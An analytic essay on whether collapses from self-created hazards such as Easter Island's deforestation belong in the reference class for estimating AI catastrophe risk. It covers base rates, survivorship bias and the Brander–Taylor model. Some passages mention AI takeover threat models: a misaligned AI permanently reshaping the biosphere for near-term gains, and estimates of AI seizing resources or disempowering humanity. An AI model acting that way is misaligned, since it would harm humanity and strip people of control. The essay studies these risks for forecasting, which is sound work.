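# Whether past societal collapses from self-created hazards belong in the reference class for AI risk

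## The argument for counting collapsed societies, and its terms

AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. For example, an AI system could help a small group design and release a pandemic pathogen. No catastrophe on that scale has happened yet, so anyone estimating the odds has to rely on other evidence, and many people use the history of earlier dangers. They usually draw the hopeful lesson that people had good reason to fear cars, nuclear weapons and industrial chemicals but found ways to live with them. Others answer that this history leaves out societies that found no way to live with the dangers they had created, such as those of Easter Island, Norse Greenland and the Maya cities.

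In a July 2023 blog post, Bill Gates argued that people can manage the risks of AI because they have managed the threats from earlier major innovations. Kelly's *Bill Gates says AI risks are real but nothing we can’t handle* (2023) quotes him as saying, "We've done it before." His main example was the car, which was introduced before seat belts, speed limits and driver's licences. Notes on the post in the Boston Global Forum's *Bill Gates* (2023) include the advice that "we can learn from what's worked in the past". This is sensible, but a sample of what has worked excludes the failures.

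Gates has since become much more pessimistic. In August 2026 he said that innovation "may be a net negative", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), and on jobs he now rejects the comparison with earlier technologies outright. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, quotes his complaint that "right now we are not preparing for it". Others have also drawn the inference from past success. *Elites and AI*, a collection of opinions that Luke Muehlhauser published in 2013 while he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a version from Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell. Sinick pointed out that the world holds more than 10,000 nuclear weapons and that only two have ever been used, meaning in war. In the same collection, the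 Stanford philosopher Ken Taylor drew the opposite lesson from nuclear weapons. He argued that they emerged in wartime, when people were unlikely to use them well, and he expected superhuman AI to emerge in similar disorder.

Some critics of the hopeful inference want to add failed technologies to the reference class. *AI risk and survivorship bias* gives the example of the airship. People who called airships too dangerous for mass transport were right, so airships never appear among the technologies whose dangers people overestimated. *We live in the luckiest timeline* adds near misses, citing 42 nuclear close calls and 57 laboratory leaks. Both papers consider only modern technology. The argument for counting collapsed societies uses cases from centuries earlier, and it needs more carefully defined terms.

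### The terms

A self-created hazard is a danger that arises from a society's own actions, whether or not the society foresaw it. A farming district that pumps out its groundwater faster than rain refills it has created such a hazard, whereas a district below a volcano faces a danger it did not create. The definition includes people who had no idea what they were doing as well as people who had years of warning.

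Societal collapse is a rapid and lasting loss of a society's political and social complexity, such as its layers of government, specialised trades and long-distance exchange. The palace states of Mycenaean Greece collapsed around 1200 BC. Within a few decades the palaces had burned and the officials who ran them had gone, and Greeks then had no writing for several centuries. Population loss, emigration and cultural change often accompany collapse, but each can also occur without it. Ireland lost about a quarter of its people to death and emigration during and after the famine of the 1840s, but its courts, landlords and government remained in place.

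A managed hazard is a self-created hazard that a society prevented, contained or adapted to without collapsing. Chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerator and spray-can chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, are a clear example. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut their production and later to end it, and the layer has begun to recover. A society that blundered for decades and took heavy losses still managed its hazard if its institutions survived. Nuclear weapons count as managed only up to now, because the hazard is ongoing.

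The ecocide thesis is the claim that a society collapsed because it destroyed the environment it depended on. The standard example is Easter Island, where the islanders cut down their forest and their society is said to have collapsed as a result.

### How three societies became warnings

Easter Island, also called Rapa Nui, lies in the south-east Pacific, more than 2,000 miles from South America. Polynesians settled it, probably around 1200, and Europeans first landed there in 1722. Norse farmers from Iceland lived along the fjords of south-west Greenland from about 985 until some time in the fifteenth century. The lowland Maya cities, in what are now Guatemala, Belize and southern Mexico, flourished from about 250 until the ninth century, when many of them began to empty.

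These three places differ geographically, but Jared Diamond, a physiologist and later geographer at the University of California, Los Angeles, was largely responsible for turning them into a set of warnings. His article *Easter's End* (1995), in the magazine Discover, presented the island's history as a chain of causes. A growing population cleared trees for gardens, fuel, canoes and the hauling of giant statues faster than the trees grew back. Without large trees, the islanders could not build seagoing canoes, so they lost porpoises and offshore fish from their diet. The bare soil eroded and dried, and crop yields fell. The island could then no longer feed the chiefs, officials and priests who had kept a complex society running. Warriors took over, rival clans pulled down each other's statues, and the population crashed to between a quarter and a tenth of its former size.

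Diamond called Easter Island "Earth writ small." He argued that a rising population was again pressing on shrinking resources, and that humanity could no more leave the planet than the islanders could leave the island. He added that if a few thousand people with stone tools could ruin their society, billions of people with machines ought to be able to do worse. If the world stayed on its 1995 course, he expected it to exhaust its major fisheries, tropical rainforests, fossil fuels and much of its soil by the mid-2040s, when his eight-year-old sons would reach the age he was then.

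Diamond thought the risk of nuclear war was receding and feared that humanity would instead decline gradually, with nobody alarmed by the change from one year to the next. The article doesn't discuss AI. The islanders had no books or histories of other doomed societies, which Diamond called a crucial difference between them and his readers. So he was using past collapses to help people avoid the next one, rather than as a forecast.

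The article mentions the Maya only in passing and the Norse not at all. Diamond covered both in detail ten years later in *Collapse* (2005), which turned the island's story into a general thesis that societies have repeatedly undermined themselves by damaging the environment they depended on, and that their survival depended largely on how they responded. His argument is more careful than its reputation suggests. He considered five kinds of cause (environmental damage, climate change, hostile neighbours, the loss of friendly trading partners and the society's own response) and wrote that he knew of no collapse caused by environmental damage alone. He also described societies that saved themselves, such as Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, which brought its deforestation under control. His definition of collapse was wider than the one used here, since it could include a drastic fall in population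 without any loss of political complexity. That difference explains some of the later dispute over his cases, though archaeologists also dispute many of his facts.

What passed into general use was shorter than the book: they cut down their trees, and they perished.

### How writers on AI have used history

Writers on AI have long looked for historical precedents, but not very far back. Before collecting the opinions in *Elites and AI*, Muehlhauser asked whether the world's elites, meaning its most powerful decision-makers, would navigate the creation of human-level AI "just fine", and asked for historical events that resembled AI risk in some important way. His own suggestions were nuclear weapons, climate change, recombinant DNA (the splicing of genes from different organisms), nanotechnology, chlorofluorocarbons, asteroids, cyberterrorism, the Spanish flu, the 2008 financial crisis and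 large wars. Nearly all of these belong to the last hundred years, and none is a collapsed society.

The gap probably comes from the question Muehlhauser asked. Someone who wants to know how present-day governments and companies will react to a technical danger has an obvious reason to study those institutions, and much less reason to study Norse chieftains. Optimism does not explain the gap, because Muehlhauser's own answer was "probably not", and he listed the financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War among the matters that elites had handled badly. His list also mixes dangers that people created with dangers they did not, such as asteroids. That is reasonable in a study of how elites respond to threats, but it means the list was never a class of self-created hazards.

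Ten years later, Freitas-Groff (2023) made a more formal attempt in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, using six reference classes for superhuman AI. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one that their outcomes inform its odds. His six were the effect of a newly capable species on other species, recognised threats of human extinction, the power of governments and corporations, earlier inventions, existing AI systems, and defects in consumer products. His estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes.

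Freitas-Groff also leaves out collapsed societies, and the outcomes he chose to measure partly explain why. He looked at how often something causes human extinction and what share of the world's resources it takes over, and the end of Norse Greenland involved neither. But his class of earlier inventions shows why someone might include the collapses. No invention has wiped out humanity, so that class contains no failures of the relevant kind, and as he acknowledges, its estimate (about 4 per cent on average) depends heavily on his starting statistical assumption. Collapsed societies would provide actual failures to count, though on a much smaller scale than extinction.

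A January 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong pairs thirteen ways that artificial superintelligence could go wrong with precedents from history, biology and business. Most of its human precedents are conquests, mutinies, frauds and industrial accidents, but it also includes "the canonical story of Easter Island". The story takes up part of one paragraph, alongside soil depletion in the ancient Mediterranean, in a section on competition that rewards harmful choices and punishes restraint. The essay uses it to illustrate how people who each make a locally sensible decision to cut or plant a little more can push their whole society into a poorer condition that it cannot reverse. It then suggests that a misaligned AI might treat the biosphere in the same way, rearranging it for near-term gains and permanently closing off valuable options.

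In that comparison, the AI corresponds to the islanders using up the forest. In the argument about reference classes, humanity corresponds to the islanders, and AI is the hazard it has made for itself. The essay is also a catalogue of things that went wrong, assembled to show that certain patterns of failure are real. It can show that such a failure is possible, but not how often societies in the same position escaped it.

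### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the case for counting the collapsed societies runs as follows.

1. The right reference class for AI is the set of hazards that societies create for themselves.
2. Some past societies failed to manage such hazards and collapsed.
3. The known cases are a fair sample of how societies have fared with such hazards.
4. What caused those failures can also operate with AI.

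Therefore the cases should lower confidence that people will manage AI.

Gates compared AI with other inventions, which leaves out deforestation. Premise 1 widens the comparison to self-created hazards, which include both deforestation and cars. It also excludes hazards that people did not create, such as Muehlhauser's asteroids.

Premise 2 holds for a society only if the society created the hazard, the society collapsed, and the hazard caused the collapse. If a drought that nobody caused emptied a city, the hazard was not self-created. If farmers sailed away over several generations, there may have been no collapse.

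Premise 3 is easy to overlook because the argument begins as a complaint about biased sampling. The argument's defenders say that optimists remember only successes, such as seat belts and the ozone layer. But the three famous collapses are also hand-picked, so replacing one list with the other reveals little about how often societies fail.

Premise 4 has to hold across several centuries and a great change in circumstances. On Diamond's account, nobody on Easter Island would have noticed the felling of the last small palm, because large palms had long since stopped mattering to anyone. By contrast, Kelly reports that in May 2023 dozens of AI researchers and technology leaders, including Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. A hazard can be self-created whether or not anyone foresaw it, so both cases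 satisfy premise 1. But foresight may make a large difference to whether the same causes of failure are at work, so a defender of the argument has to say what the islanders and the AI companies share. Diamond's own candidate was vested interests that override whoever gives the warning.

The conclusion supports lower confidence that AI will go well, but doesn't establish how much lower. It is aimed at optimists whose confidence rests on the record of dangers overcome. Someone who expects AI to go well because of a technical result about how to control it could grant all four premises and remain almost as confident. For someone who reasons as Gates did in 2023, the size of the change depends on how many of the three societies survive scrutiny under premise 2 and how many managed hazards are also in the class.

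## What earns a case a place in a reference class

The argument's first premise is that the right reference class for AI is the set of hazards that societies create for themselves. Calling any one class "right" is doubtful, because every event belongs to many classes, those classes often give different odds, and counting cases can't show which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it limits what anyone can infer from Easter Island as much as what Gates could infer from cars.

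### One event, many classes

A base rate is the share of cases in a reference class that had a given outcome. If 2 in every 100 men aged thirty die within a year, the base rate of death for that class is 2 per cent, which is a sensible first guess at a thirty-year-old man's risk if we know nothing else about him. The Victorian logician John Venn asked what to do when we know more. He imagined a John Smith who is thirty, lives in India and has cancer, and so belongs to three reference classes. In Venn's made-up figures, 98 in 100 men of thirty survive the year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer.

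Venn thought the difficulty was minor when one class is contained in another. A forecaster can narrow the class from animals to men to thirty-year-old men, because each step makes its members more like Smith, and stop when the class becomes too small to give stable figures. Hans Reichenbach, the twentieth-century philosopher of science who named the problem, made it a rule to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics.

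The rule breaks down when classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose, Venn wrote, that nine in ten English people who live in Madeira suffer for it, and that nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) benefit. Both statistics apply to an Englishman with consumption, but he can't use them to decide whether to go until somebody counts consumptive Englishmen. In practice people would trust the figure for consumption, because the state of a man's lungs probably affects his health more than his birthplace does. But Venn pointed out that this reasoning relies on knowledge that isn't in the two statistics.

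Like the consumptive Englishman, AI belongs to more than one class. It is an invention, like the car, and a self-created hazard, like deforestation. If it becomes more capable than people, it also resembles a newly arrived species that can outcompete the ones already there. Nothing else in history belongs to all three classes, so there are no past outcomes to count for that combination. Anyone who prefers one class to the others has to defend the choice with a view about causes, as Venn did with the lungs.

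Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the main rivals to frequentism have their own versions of the problem, including the theory that probabilities are degrees of belief. People usually treat it as a defect of frequentism, the theory that a probability is a frequency within some class. Some variants of the rival theories avoid the problem, but in his view they leave it unclear why anyone should use probabilities to guide decisions. He also divided the problem in two. The first part is what the probability of an event really is, and he thought this dissolves once people accept that every probability is conditional. Smith, for example, has one chance of dying in Madeira given that he is English and another given that he has consumption, but no unconditional chance. The second part is which of those chances should guide a decision, and Hájek conceded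 that this part remains.

On that view, "the probability of an AI catastrophe" is incomplete until the speaker says what it is conditional on. Insurers can tolerate the reference class problem because they make many predictions at once. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, a 2025 paper, argues that purely statistical tools can keep the problem small across a large set of predictions. The same tools cannot solve it for an individual case, such as the arrival of advanced AI.

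### Why anyone starts from base rates

The main argument for using reference classes, rather than only thinking hard about AI itself, comes from psychology. In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team in Israel to write a school curriculum about decision making. After a year he asked everyone to write down how much longer they would need, and the answers ran from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar groups had fared. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The team ignored this and finished about eight years later.

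Kahneman called the team's first method the inside view, a forecast built from the plans and details of the case at hand. The outside view sets those details aside and bases the forecast on how similar cases turned out. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo wrote that decision makers have a strong tendency to see their problems as unique, and so neglect the statistics of the past. As a result, their forecasts are often too optimistic.

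This is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that AI is simply different. But Kahneman himself attached a condition in an extract published by the McKinsey Quarterly, where he said the outside view shows roughly where the answer lies "if the reference class is properly chosen". He also called the accuracy of the forecast in his own example a fluke. The curriculum team at least had an obvious class, and its members didn't argue about whether other curriculum teams belonged in it.

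Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson have argued for years about whether AI has a reference class. In a mailing-list exchange titled *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote that an outside view needs data that is close to "independent and identically distributed", meaning that every case comes from the same process and none influences another. He saw no past situations similar enough to AI, and thought that people tend to pick their analogies after deciding what the answer ought to be. Hanson (2005) replied that useful comparisons don't need data that good. He suggested a class that was unflattering to Yudkowsky, made up of past predictions of events that the predictor had called too different from everything else to compare.

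Yudkowsky developed his objection in a later blog post, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. He accepted the experiments, including one in which students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline, finished one day before it, and said when asked that this was what usually happened. A forecaster who has watched the same student hand in many essays can reasonably rely on that record alone, because the next essay will be much like the earlier ones.

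People couldn't agree on a reference class for AI. One commenter put belief in a coming AI revolution in the class of beliefs in the arrival of a new world, and said that class had a success rate of zero. Hanson used a class of four jumps in the rate of growth (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and inferred that after the next jump the economy would double every week or two. Yudkowsky called this game "reference class tennis" and wrote that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and would conclude that forecasts of business as usual would look foolish. Whatever happens, one of them can say afterwards that it resembled their class and not the others.

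Yudkowsky objected most to using a reference class to end a discussion, as if any further argument about how AI works could only make the estimate worse. Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion and had spent a great deal of time on Yudkowsky's detailed arguments. He proposed that each side examine how reliable its own abstractions, including "intelligence" and "self-improving", had been in the past.

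Both men would allow more argument than the slogans suggest. Yudkowsky is right that experiments on homework do little to justify relying on a class of four growth spurts, and they would do even less for a class of three ruined societies. But Kahneman's team also reasoned in detail about the case at hand when it arrived at its mistaken estimate of 30 months. It is sensible to start with a reference class and then consider arguments about causes, rather than stop at "We've done it before" or "they cut down their trees."

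### An attempt to use many classes at once

Freitas-Groff responded to reference class tennis by collecting many classes and checking how much their results differed. He argued that some classes are more plausible than others even when none is perfect, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

Freitas-Groff worked out results for periods of ten and fifty years and for the whole life of a technology or species, then averaged them, giving less weight to near-duplicates and to comparisons he found weak. He gave the most weight to the class of newly capable species, followed by recognised extinction threats. The table gives his fifty-year results for five of his six classes. For the sixth, governments and corporations, he measured only their share of resources.

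| AI classed as | What he measured | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newly capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| A threatening invention | Chance of human extinction | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| A consumer product | Share with a serious defect | Near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| An AI system like those already in use | Chance of killing 8 billion people | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
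| A recognised extinction threat | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. The averages cover outcomes as different as a car with faulty brakes and an extinct species, and Freitas-Groff thought the figures for products and existing AI systems provided little information.

The choice of which members to count within a class matters almost as much. About half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out after humans reached their lands. If humans are the only relevant newcomer, the figure for the class is 50 per cent. But chimpanzees and gorillas are intelligent too, and as far as Freitas-Groff knew, they had driven nothing to extinction. Averaging the human figure over the eight species of great ape lowers it to about 6 per cent, and averaging it over 450 species of primate lowers it to 0.1 per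 cent.

For inventions, too, how reassuring a clean record is depends on how many separate trials it contains. Because no invention has caused extinction, the estimated chance of extinction under Freitas-Groff's starting assumption falls as the number of safe inventions rises. His estimate was 5 per cent when he grouped threatening inventions into broad categories, of which his figures imply nine, and 0.6 per cent when he counted them singly, which implies about eighty. Nine successes also rule out little. Even if each category had carried a 40 per cent chance of extinction, humanity would still have had about a 1 in 100 chance of getting through all nine.

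The average chance of extinction across the classes was between about 0.03 and 4 per cent, depending on the kind of average. AI's expected share of the resources that humans now control was between 16 and 26 per cent. Freitas-Groff inferred that single-digit or low double-digit estimates of existential risk (which for him includes the permanent disempowerment of humanity) are consistent with the historical classes. Only the megafauna class implied a higher chance of extinction. He also conceded that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large".

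He came closest to including collapsed societies in the category of governments and corporations, where he considered using the disappearance of indigenous peoples, measured by the projected loss of 90 per cent of minority languages. He decided against it because much of that loss reflects absorption into larger societies, which isn't much like extinction. A similar doubt applies to any abandoned settlement whose people may have moved elsewhere.

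The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such exercises cannot produce a usable number. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they place forecasts on a spectrum by how closely the past resembles the event being forecast. Coin tosses are at one end. Car insurance comes next, where the choice of data might shift an estimate by 20 per cent, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder because, for example, a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Human extinction from AI is much further along the spectrum, and they say it has no reference class. In their view, animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

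Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise the alternative, which is to ask forecasters for their judgement. In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38 per cent. Their written explanations contained much speculation and little quantitative modelling. Track records cannot show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor compared a perfect forecaster with an otherwise identical one who never gives a probability below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better.

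Narayanan and Kapoor are arguing against governments that restrict people's freedom based on such numbers, and their objection to that use is strong. It is weaker against someone who only wants to know whether history should make them calmer or more worried. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that past breakthroughs and catastrophes can offer qualitative insight, and they describe AI's lack of a reference class as "a matter of degree, not kind". If so, a distant class should get little weight, but not necessarily zero.

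So premise 1 is too strong, because self-created hazards are only one of several eligible classes. The best argument for using this class is causal, since people who create a hazard usually gain from the activity behind it, which gives them a reason to continue and to resist anyone who wants them to stop. That applies to woodcutters, refrigerator manufacturers and AI companies, but not to asteroids. The drawback is that the class is broad, because almost everything people do creates some hazard. A class of modern inventions resembles AI more closely, but Freitas-Groff's version has no failures and perhaps only nine members. Venn described this same trade-off between resemblance and number of cases, and a careful forecaster would look at both classes.

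### Failures missing from the record

Those who would include collapsed societies in the reference class can also argue that the optimists' evidence leaves out failures. One version of this argument concerns survivorship bias, the error of judging from cases that passed a selection process while overlooking those that did not.

The critic who gave the airship example was answering two well-known optimists. The investor Marc Andreessen had compared fear of AI with the myth of Prometheus, noting that fire can burn down cities but became a foundation of civilisation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had reminded a debate audience that Socrates opposed writing, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people once thought train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. Both implied that people usually overestimate the dangers of new technologies,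 so they are probably overestimating those of AI.

But fire, writing, printing and trains are on the list because they turned out to be safe enough to keep. They support only the claim that people overestimate the dangers of technologies that turn out to be safe. Applying that claim to AI assumes that AI will turn out to be safe, which is the point in dispute. The critic partly accepted the reply that existing regulations will catch the dangers, but saw no reason to expect rules written for other purposes to cover everything that AI might do.

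The objection succeeds, and the remedy is to list every technology that attracted serious warnings and check how often the warnings were right. Asbestos and leaded petrol would then appear alongside trains. Deforestation on Easter Island would not, because felling trees was not a new technology and no record survives of anyone warning against it. Survivorship bias therefore justifies adding failed technologies to the optimists' list, but it justifies adding the islanders only if one already accepts the wider class in premise 1.

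The other version concerns an observer selection effect, which skews the evidence because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. Imagine a hundred inhabited planets. Half of them have a great war, and each war has an 80 per cent chance of killing everyone, so forty planets are left with no survivors. Of the other sixty, ten remember a war, so their inhabitants would conclude that great wars strike one planet in six, when they struck one in two. None of the sixty would have an extinction of its own inhabitants on record. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the "anthropic shadow". It hides more of the record for deadlier types of disaster.

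An isolated society, by contrast, can fail completely and still leave a record, because people elsewhere survive to visit the place or dig it up. On this argument, the failures of isolated societies may be the only total failures anyone could observe. Leaving them out would then guarantee a record with no total failures.

The argument is ingenious, but it covers less than it appears to. For most of history there were no global failures to hide. Palladium's *New Optimism Ignores Our Potential for Catastrophe* points out that no rerun of the Thirty Years' War with seventeenth-century weapons could have threatened the whole species. The effect therefore matters mainly for the period since 1945. Freitas-Groff thought that man-made threats such as nuclear war were too recent for the effect to distort them heavily. That is true if the yearly risk has been low, but eighty years is long enough to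 hide a higher one. At 2 per cent a year, only about one world in five would have survived. The effect also applies to extinction but not to every AI risk, since a permanent loss of human control could leave billions of people alive to notice it.

Near misses stay visible too. In October 1962 the US Navy dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine off Cuba that had lost contact with Moscow. According to Palladium, the captain and the political officer wanted to fire a nuclear weapon, and the launch did not happen only because it also needed the agreement of a third officer, Vasily Arkhipov, who refused. Someone worried about hidden failures can learn more from this episode than from the collapse of an island society, because it involved modern states and a hazard that could have spread across the world. But it is hard to judge how near the miss was.

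Both selection arguments give good reason to think that a list of successes is skewed, but adding societies because they collapsed also selects on the outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 societies cut down most of their trees and 5 of them collapsed as a result. An optimist lists 20 modern hazards, all managed. A critic adds the 5 collapses and gets a failure rate of 5 in 25, or 20 per cent. Neither has counted the 95 societies that cut down most of their trees without collapsing. Including them lowers the rate to 5 in 120, or about 4 per cent.

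The missing 95 are easy to overlook because a village that changed its tree-felling rules in time to avoid collapse leaves very little to dig up, while ruins attract archaeologists and readers.

Researchers can select cases by their outcome and still learn about causes, provided they include a comparison group. Medical researchers learned that smoking causes lung cancer partly by comparing people who had the disease with similar people who didn't. They couldn't use those studies to estimate how common lung cancer is, because they had decided in advance how many patients to include.

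### Four tests for a case, and three uses

These difficulties suggest four tests that a collapsed society should pass before anyone counts it.

1. The rule for membership makes no reference to how the case ended.
2. The facts of the case are well established.
3. The causes of the outcome could also operate with AI.
4. The same rule brings in the successes.

The first test is harder to pass than it looks, mostly because researchers will want to include only serious hazards. If they judge a hazard serious mainly because the society collapsed, the class will contain only collapses. They need a measure that could have been taken beforehand, such as the share of a community's food that depended on the damaged resource.

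For a collapsed society, the second test amounts to premise 2, that the society caused its own collapse. A vivid story can keep circulating for decades after specialists have come to doubt it, and including it makes a base rate less reliable. Successes need checking just as carefully. If a forest recovered because half the population had died of disease, its recovery is little evidence of good management.

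A reference class should group cases by shared causes, as Venn did when he chose lungs over birthplace, because two cases can share a label and have little else in common. Freitas-Groff's megafauna cases show how to look for causes. Humans appear to have wiped out 62 to 80 per cent of the large animals in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11 to 26 per cent in Africa and Eurasia. The contrast suggests that sudden arrival made extinction more likely, which raises the question of whether AI will arrive suddenly. Finding a cause this way requires cases that vary, so three collapses with nothing to compare them with would not be enough.

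The fourth test also requires counting successes and failures at the same scale. If a few thousand islanders ruining their forest counts as a failure, then the same number saving theirs must count as a success. The researcher also has to choose a unit and keep to it. The repair of the ozone layer could be one success for humanity or nearly two hundred successes for separate countries, and the choice would change the base rate in the same way that counting inventions singly changed Freitas-Groff's. Gates's example of the car does badly on this test too, since he chose it because people had learned to live with cars.

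How much a failed test matters depends on how the case is used. A case counted in a base rate must pass all four tests, because a base rate is a frequency and failing any of the tests distorts it.

Proving that something can happen requires much less. A single well-documented society that destroyed itself would refute the claim that societies always stop in time, even if someone had gone looking for such a case. The second test is the essential one here, because the case must have actually happened. Relevance still limits what the case proves. A collapsed island would show that a small society can ruin itself, but further argument would be needed to show that a global one can, or that AI could be the means.

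A case can also illustrate a mechanism, as Easter Island did in the LessWrong essay about choices that are sensible for each person but ruinous for all of them. An illustration doesn't need to be true. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the same mechanism famous in 1968 with an imaginary pasture, where each herder gains by adding another animal and the herders keep adding them until the grass is gone. If the accepted history of Easter Island turned out to be wrong, the story could still illustrate the mechanism as well as Hardin's pasture does, but it would no longer be evidence that the mechanism had ever brought down a society.

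## Easter Island: environmental damage without a proven collapse

Easter Island is the best known of the three cases, but its place in the argument depends on a self-inflicted population crash that probably never happened. The islanders began the process that destroyed their forest, but most recent studies have found no sign of a large fall in population before Europeans arrived in 1722. The only undisputed crash came in the 1860s, when slave traders from Peru carried off about a third of the islanders and smallpox killed most of the rest.

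Premise 2 requires a self-created hazard that caused a collapse. There is strong evidence of such a hazard on Easter Island but only weak evidence of a collapse before 1722, so the case does not clearly meet this requirement.

### The ecocide thesis in numbers

Testing Diamond's story of collapse requires figures and dates. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues tested one version in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (2024). In that version, the population grew to about 15,000 before deforestation and the loss of wildlife led to famine, war and eventually cannibalism, and in the 1600s the population crashed and statue carving abruptly stopped.

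Europeans who visited in the 1700s estimated that between 1,500 and 3,000 people lived on the island. If there had once been 15,000, only 10 to 20 per cent had survived. Diamond's 1995 article gave a range of 10 to 25 per cent.

The figure of 15,000 is an estimate, since nobody counted the islanders at their supposed peak. Researchers have suggested peaks from 7,000 to 20,000, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Easter Island Did Not Collapse From Overuse of Resources After All* mentions a figure as high as 25,000. These estimates are based partly on the statues. The largest that the islanders moved weigh more than 80 tons, and a few thousand people on a poor, treeless island seemed incapable of moving them. The supposed crash is the difference between this inferred peak and the population that visitors observed, so if the island never held many more than 3,000 people, there was no crash.

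A late settlement date also makes a very large peak harder to believe. Most recent estimates put the settlers' arrival between 1200 and 1280. To grow from 40 settlers in 1200 to 15,000 people by 1600, the population would have had to increase by about 1.5 per cent a year. That is fast for farmers with stone tools, though not impossible on an empty island. Growth of about 0.8 per cent a year would have produced the 3,000 people living there in 1722 without any crash.

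### A model of people and palms

Two economists, Brander and Taylor (1998), in *The Simple Economics of Easter Island*, gave the thesis a mathematical form. They treated people as a predator, and the forest and its soil as the prey. Two equations give the rate at which each changes:

dS/dt = rS(1 − S/K) − αβLS

dL/dt = L(b − d + φαβS)

Here S is the stock of forest and soil, L is the number of people, and t is time in decades. The other symbols are constants.

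| Symbol | Meaning | Value for Easter Island |
|---|---|---|
| K | The largest stock the island can hold | 12,000 units |
| r | How fast a small stock grows back | 0.04, or 4% a decade |
| α | How productive a person's labour is at harvesting | 0.00001 |
| β | The share of labour that goes into harvesting | 0.4 |
| b − d | The birth rate minus the death rate when there is nothing to harvest | −0.1, or a loss of 10% a decade |
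| φ | How strongly each person's consumption raises population growth | 4 |

The first equation is regrowth minus harvest. Regrowth is slow when little forest remains to spread and when the island is nearly full. The harvest rises with the population and with the size of the stock, because a rich forest is easier to exploit. In the second equation, the population shrinks by a tenth each decade if there is nothing to harvest. Higher consumption per person raises births relative to deaths. With the values in the table, the population grows when the stock is above 6,250 units and shrinks when it is below.

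The simulation begins with 40 settlers and a full forest. The population grows to about 10,000, by which time the forest has shrunk to 6,250 units. People are then harvesting 250 units a decade, while only 120 grow back. The forest therefore keeps shrinking, each person gets less, and deaths exceed births for centuries. By 1722 about 3,800 people are left, not far from the 3,000 that Europeans estimated.

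In the model, a faster-growing palm would prevent this. The Easter Island palm took 40 to 60 years to bear fruit, whereas the coconut and the Fiji fan palm, which are common elsewhere in Polynesia, take seven to ten. Brander and Taylor represented the faster palms by raising the forest's growth rate, r, to 0.35 and keeping everything else the same. The forest then regrows almost as quickly as people harvest it, and the population levels off, peaking at 42,245 and settling at 41,927, a fall of less than 1 per cent. They suggested that this difference could explain why Easter Island crashed and the larger islands of Polynesia did not.

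They also admitted that their method of estimating r from the years a palm takes to fruit was very rough. The result is sensitive to r. They wrote that even at 0.15 or 0.2, the crash would be too small for archaeologists to notice.

The model shows how people could ruin themselves without any single generation being obviously reckless. Brander and Taylor calculated that even when the forest was disappearing fastest, it would have shrunk by no more than 5 per cent over a typical lifetime of about 30 years, and hardly anyone who planted a palm would have lived to use it. But the model is not evidence that the crash happened, because Brander and Taylor took the decline as known and chose values that roughly reproduced it. The model's match with the island's history is therefore partly a result of those choices. They called the match "tentative support" for their theory.

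Archaeologists have since moved the settlement date to about 1200, and the model now fits the evidence less well. Brander and Taylor started their simulation in about 400, and the population took some 900 years to peak. Starting from 1200, it would peak in about 2100. Even at its fastest, with the forest intact, the model's population grows by only about 9 per cent a decade. At that rate 40 people would need 600 years to become 10,000, so the population couldn't reach that size before 1800, long after Europeans had found a small population on a treeless island. Other parameter values could speed up the model, but someone would have to show that they were realistic.

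Two of the model's simplifications also matter for premise 2. First, it has no chiefs, priests or clans, so it can produce a loss of population but not of political complexity. The population loss is also gradual, averaging about 0.2 per cent a year over four centuries, and people living through it might not have called it a crash. Second, the model assumes that anyone may take as much as they like from the forest, with no rules or owners. Brander and Taylor conceded that differences in institutions might explain why some Polynesian islands fared better than others. Taylor's *Environmental crises past present and future* later extended the model with rules against overharvesting and a tipping point beyond which both the resource and the people die out. In this version, more effective rules kept the island further from that point.

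### How the forest disappeared

Almost everyone agrees that Easter Island once had an extensive palm forest and had lost nearly all of it by the time Europeans arrived. They disagree about how much of the loss was due to people cutting and burning trees and how much was due to rats.

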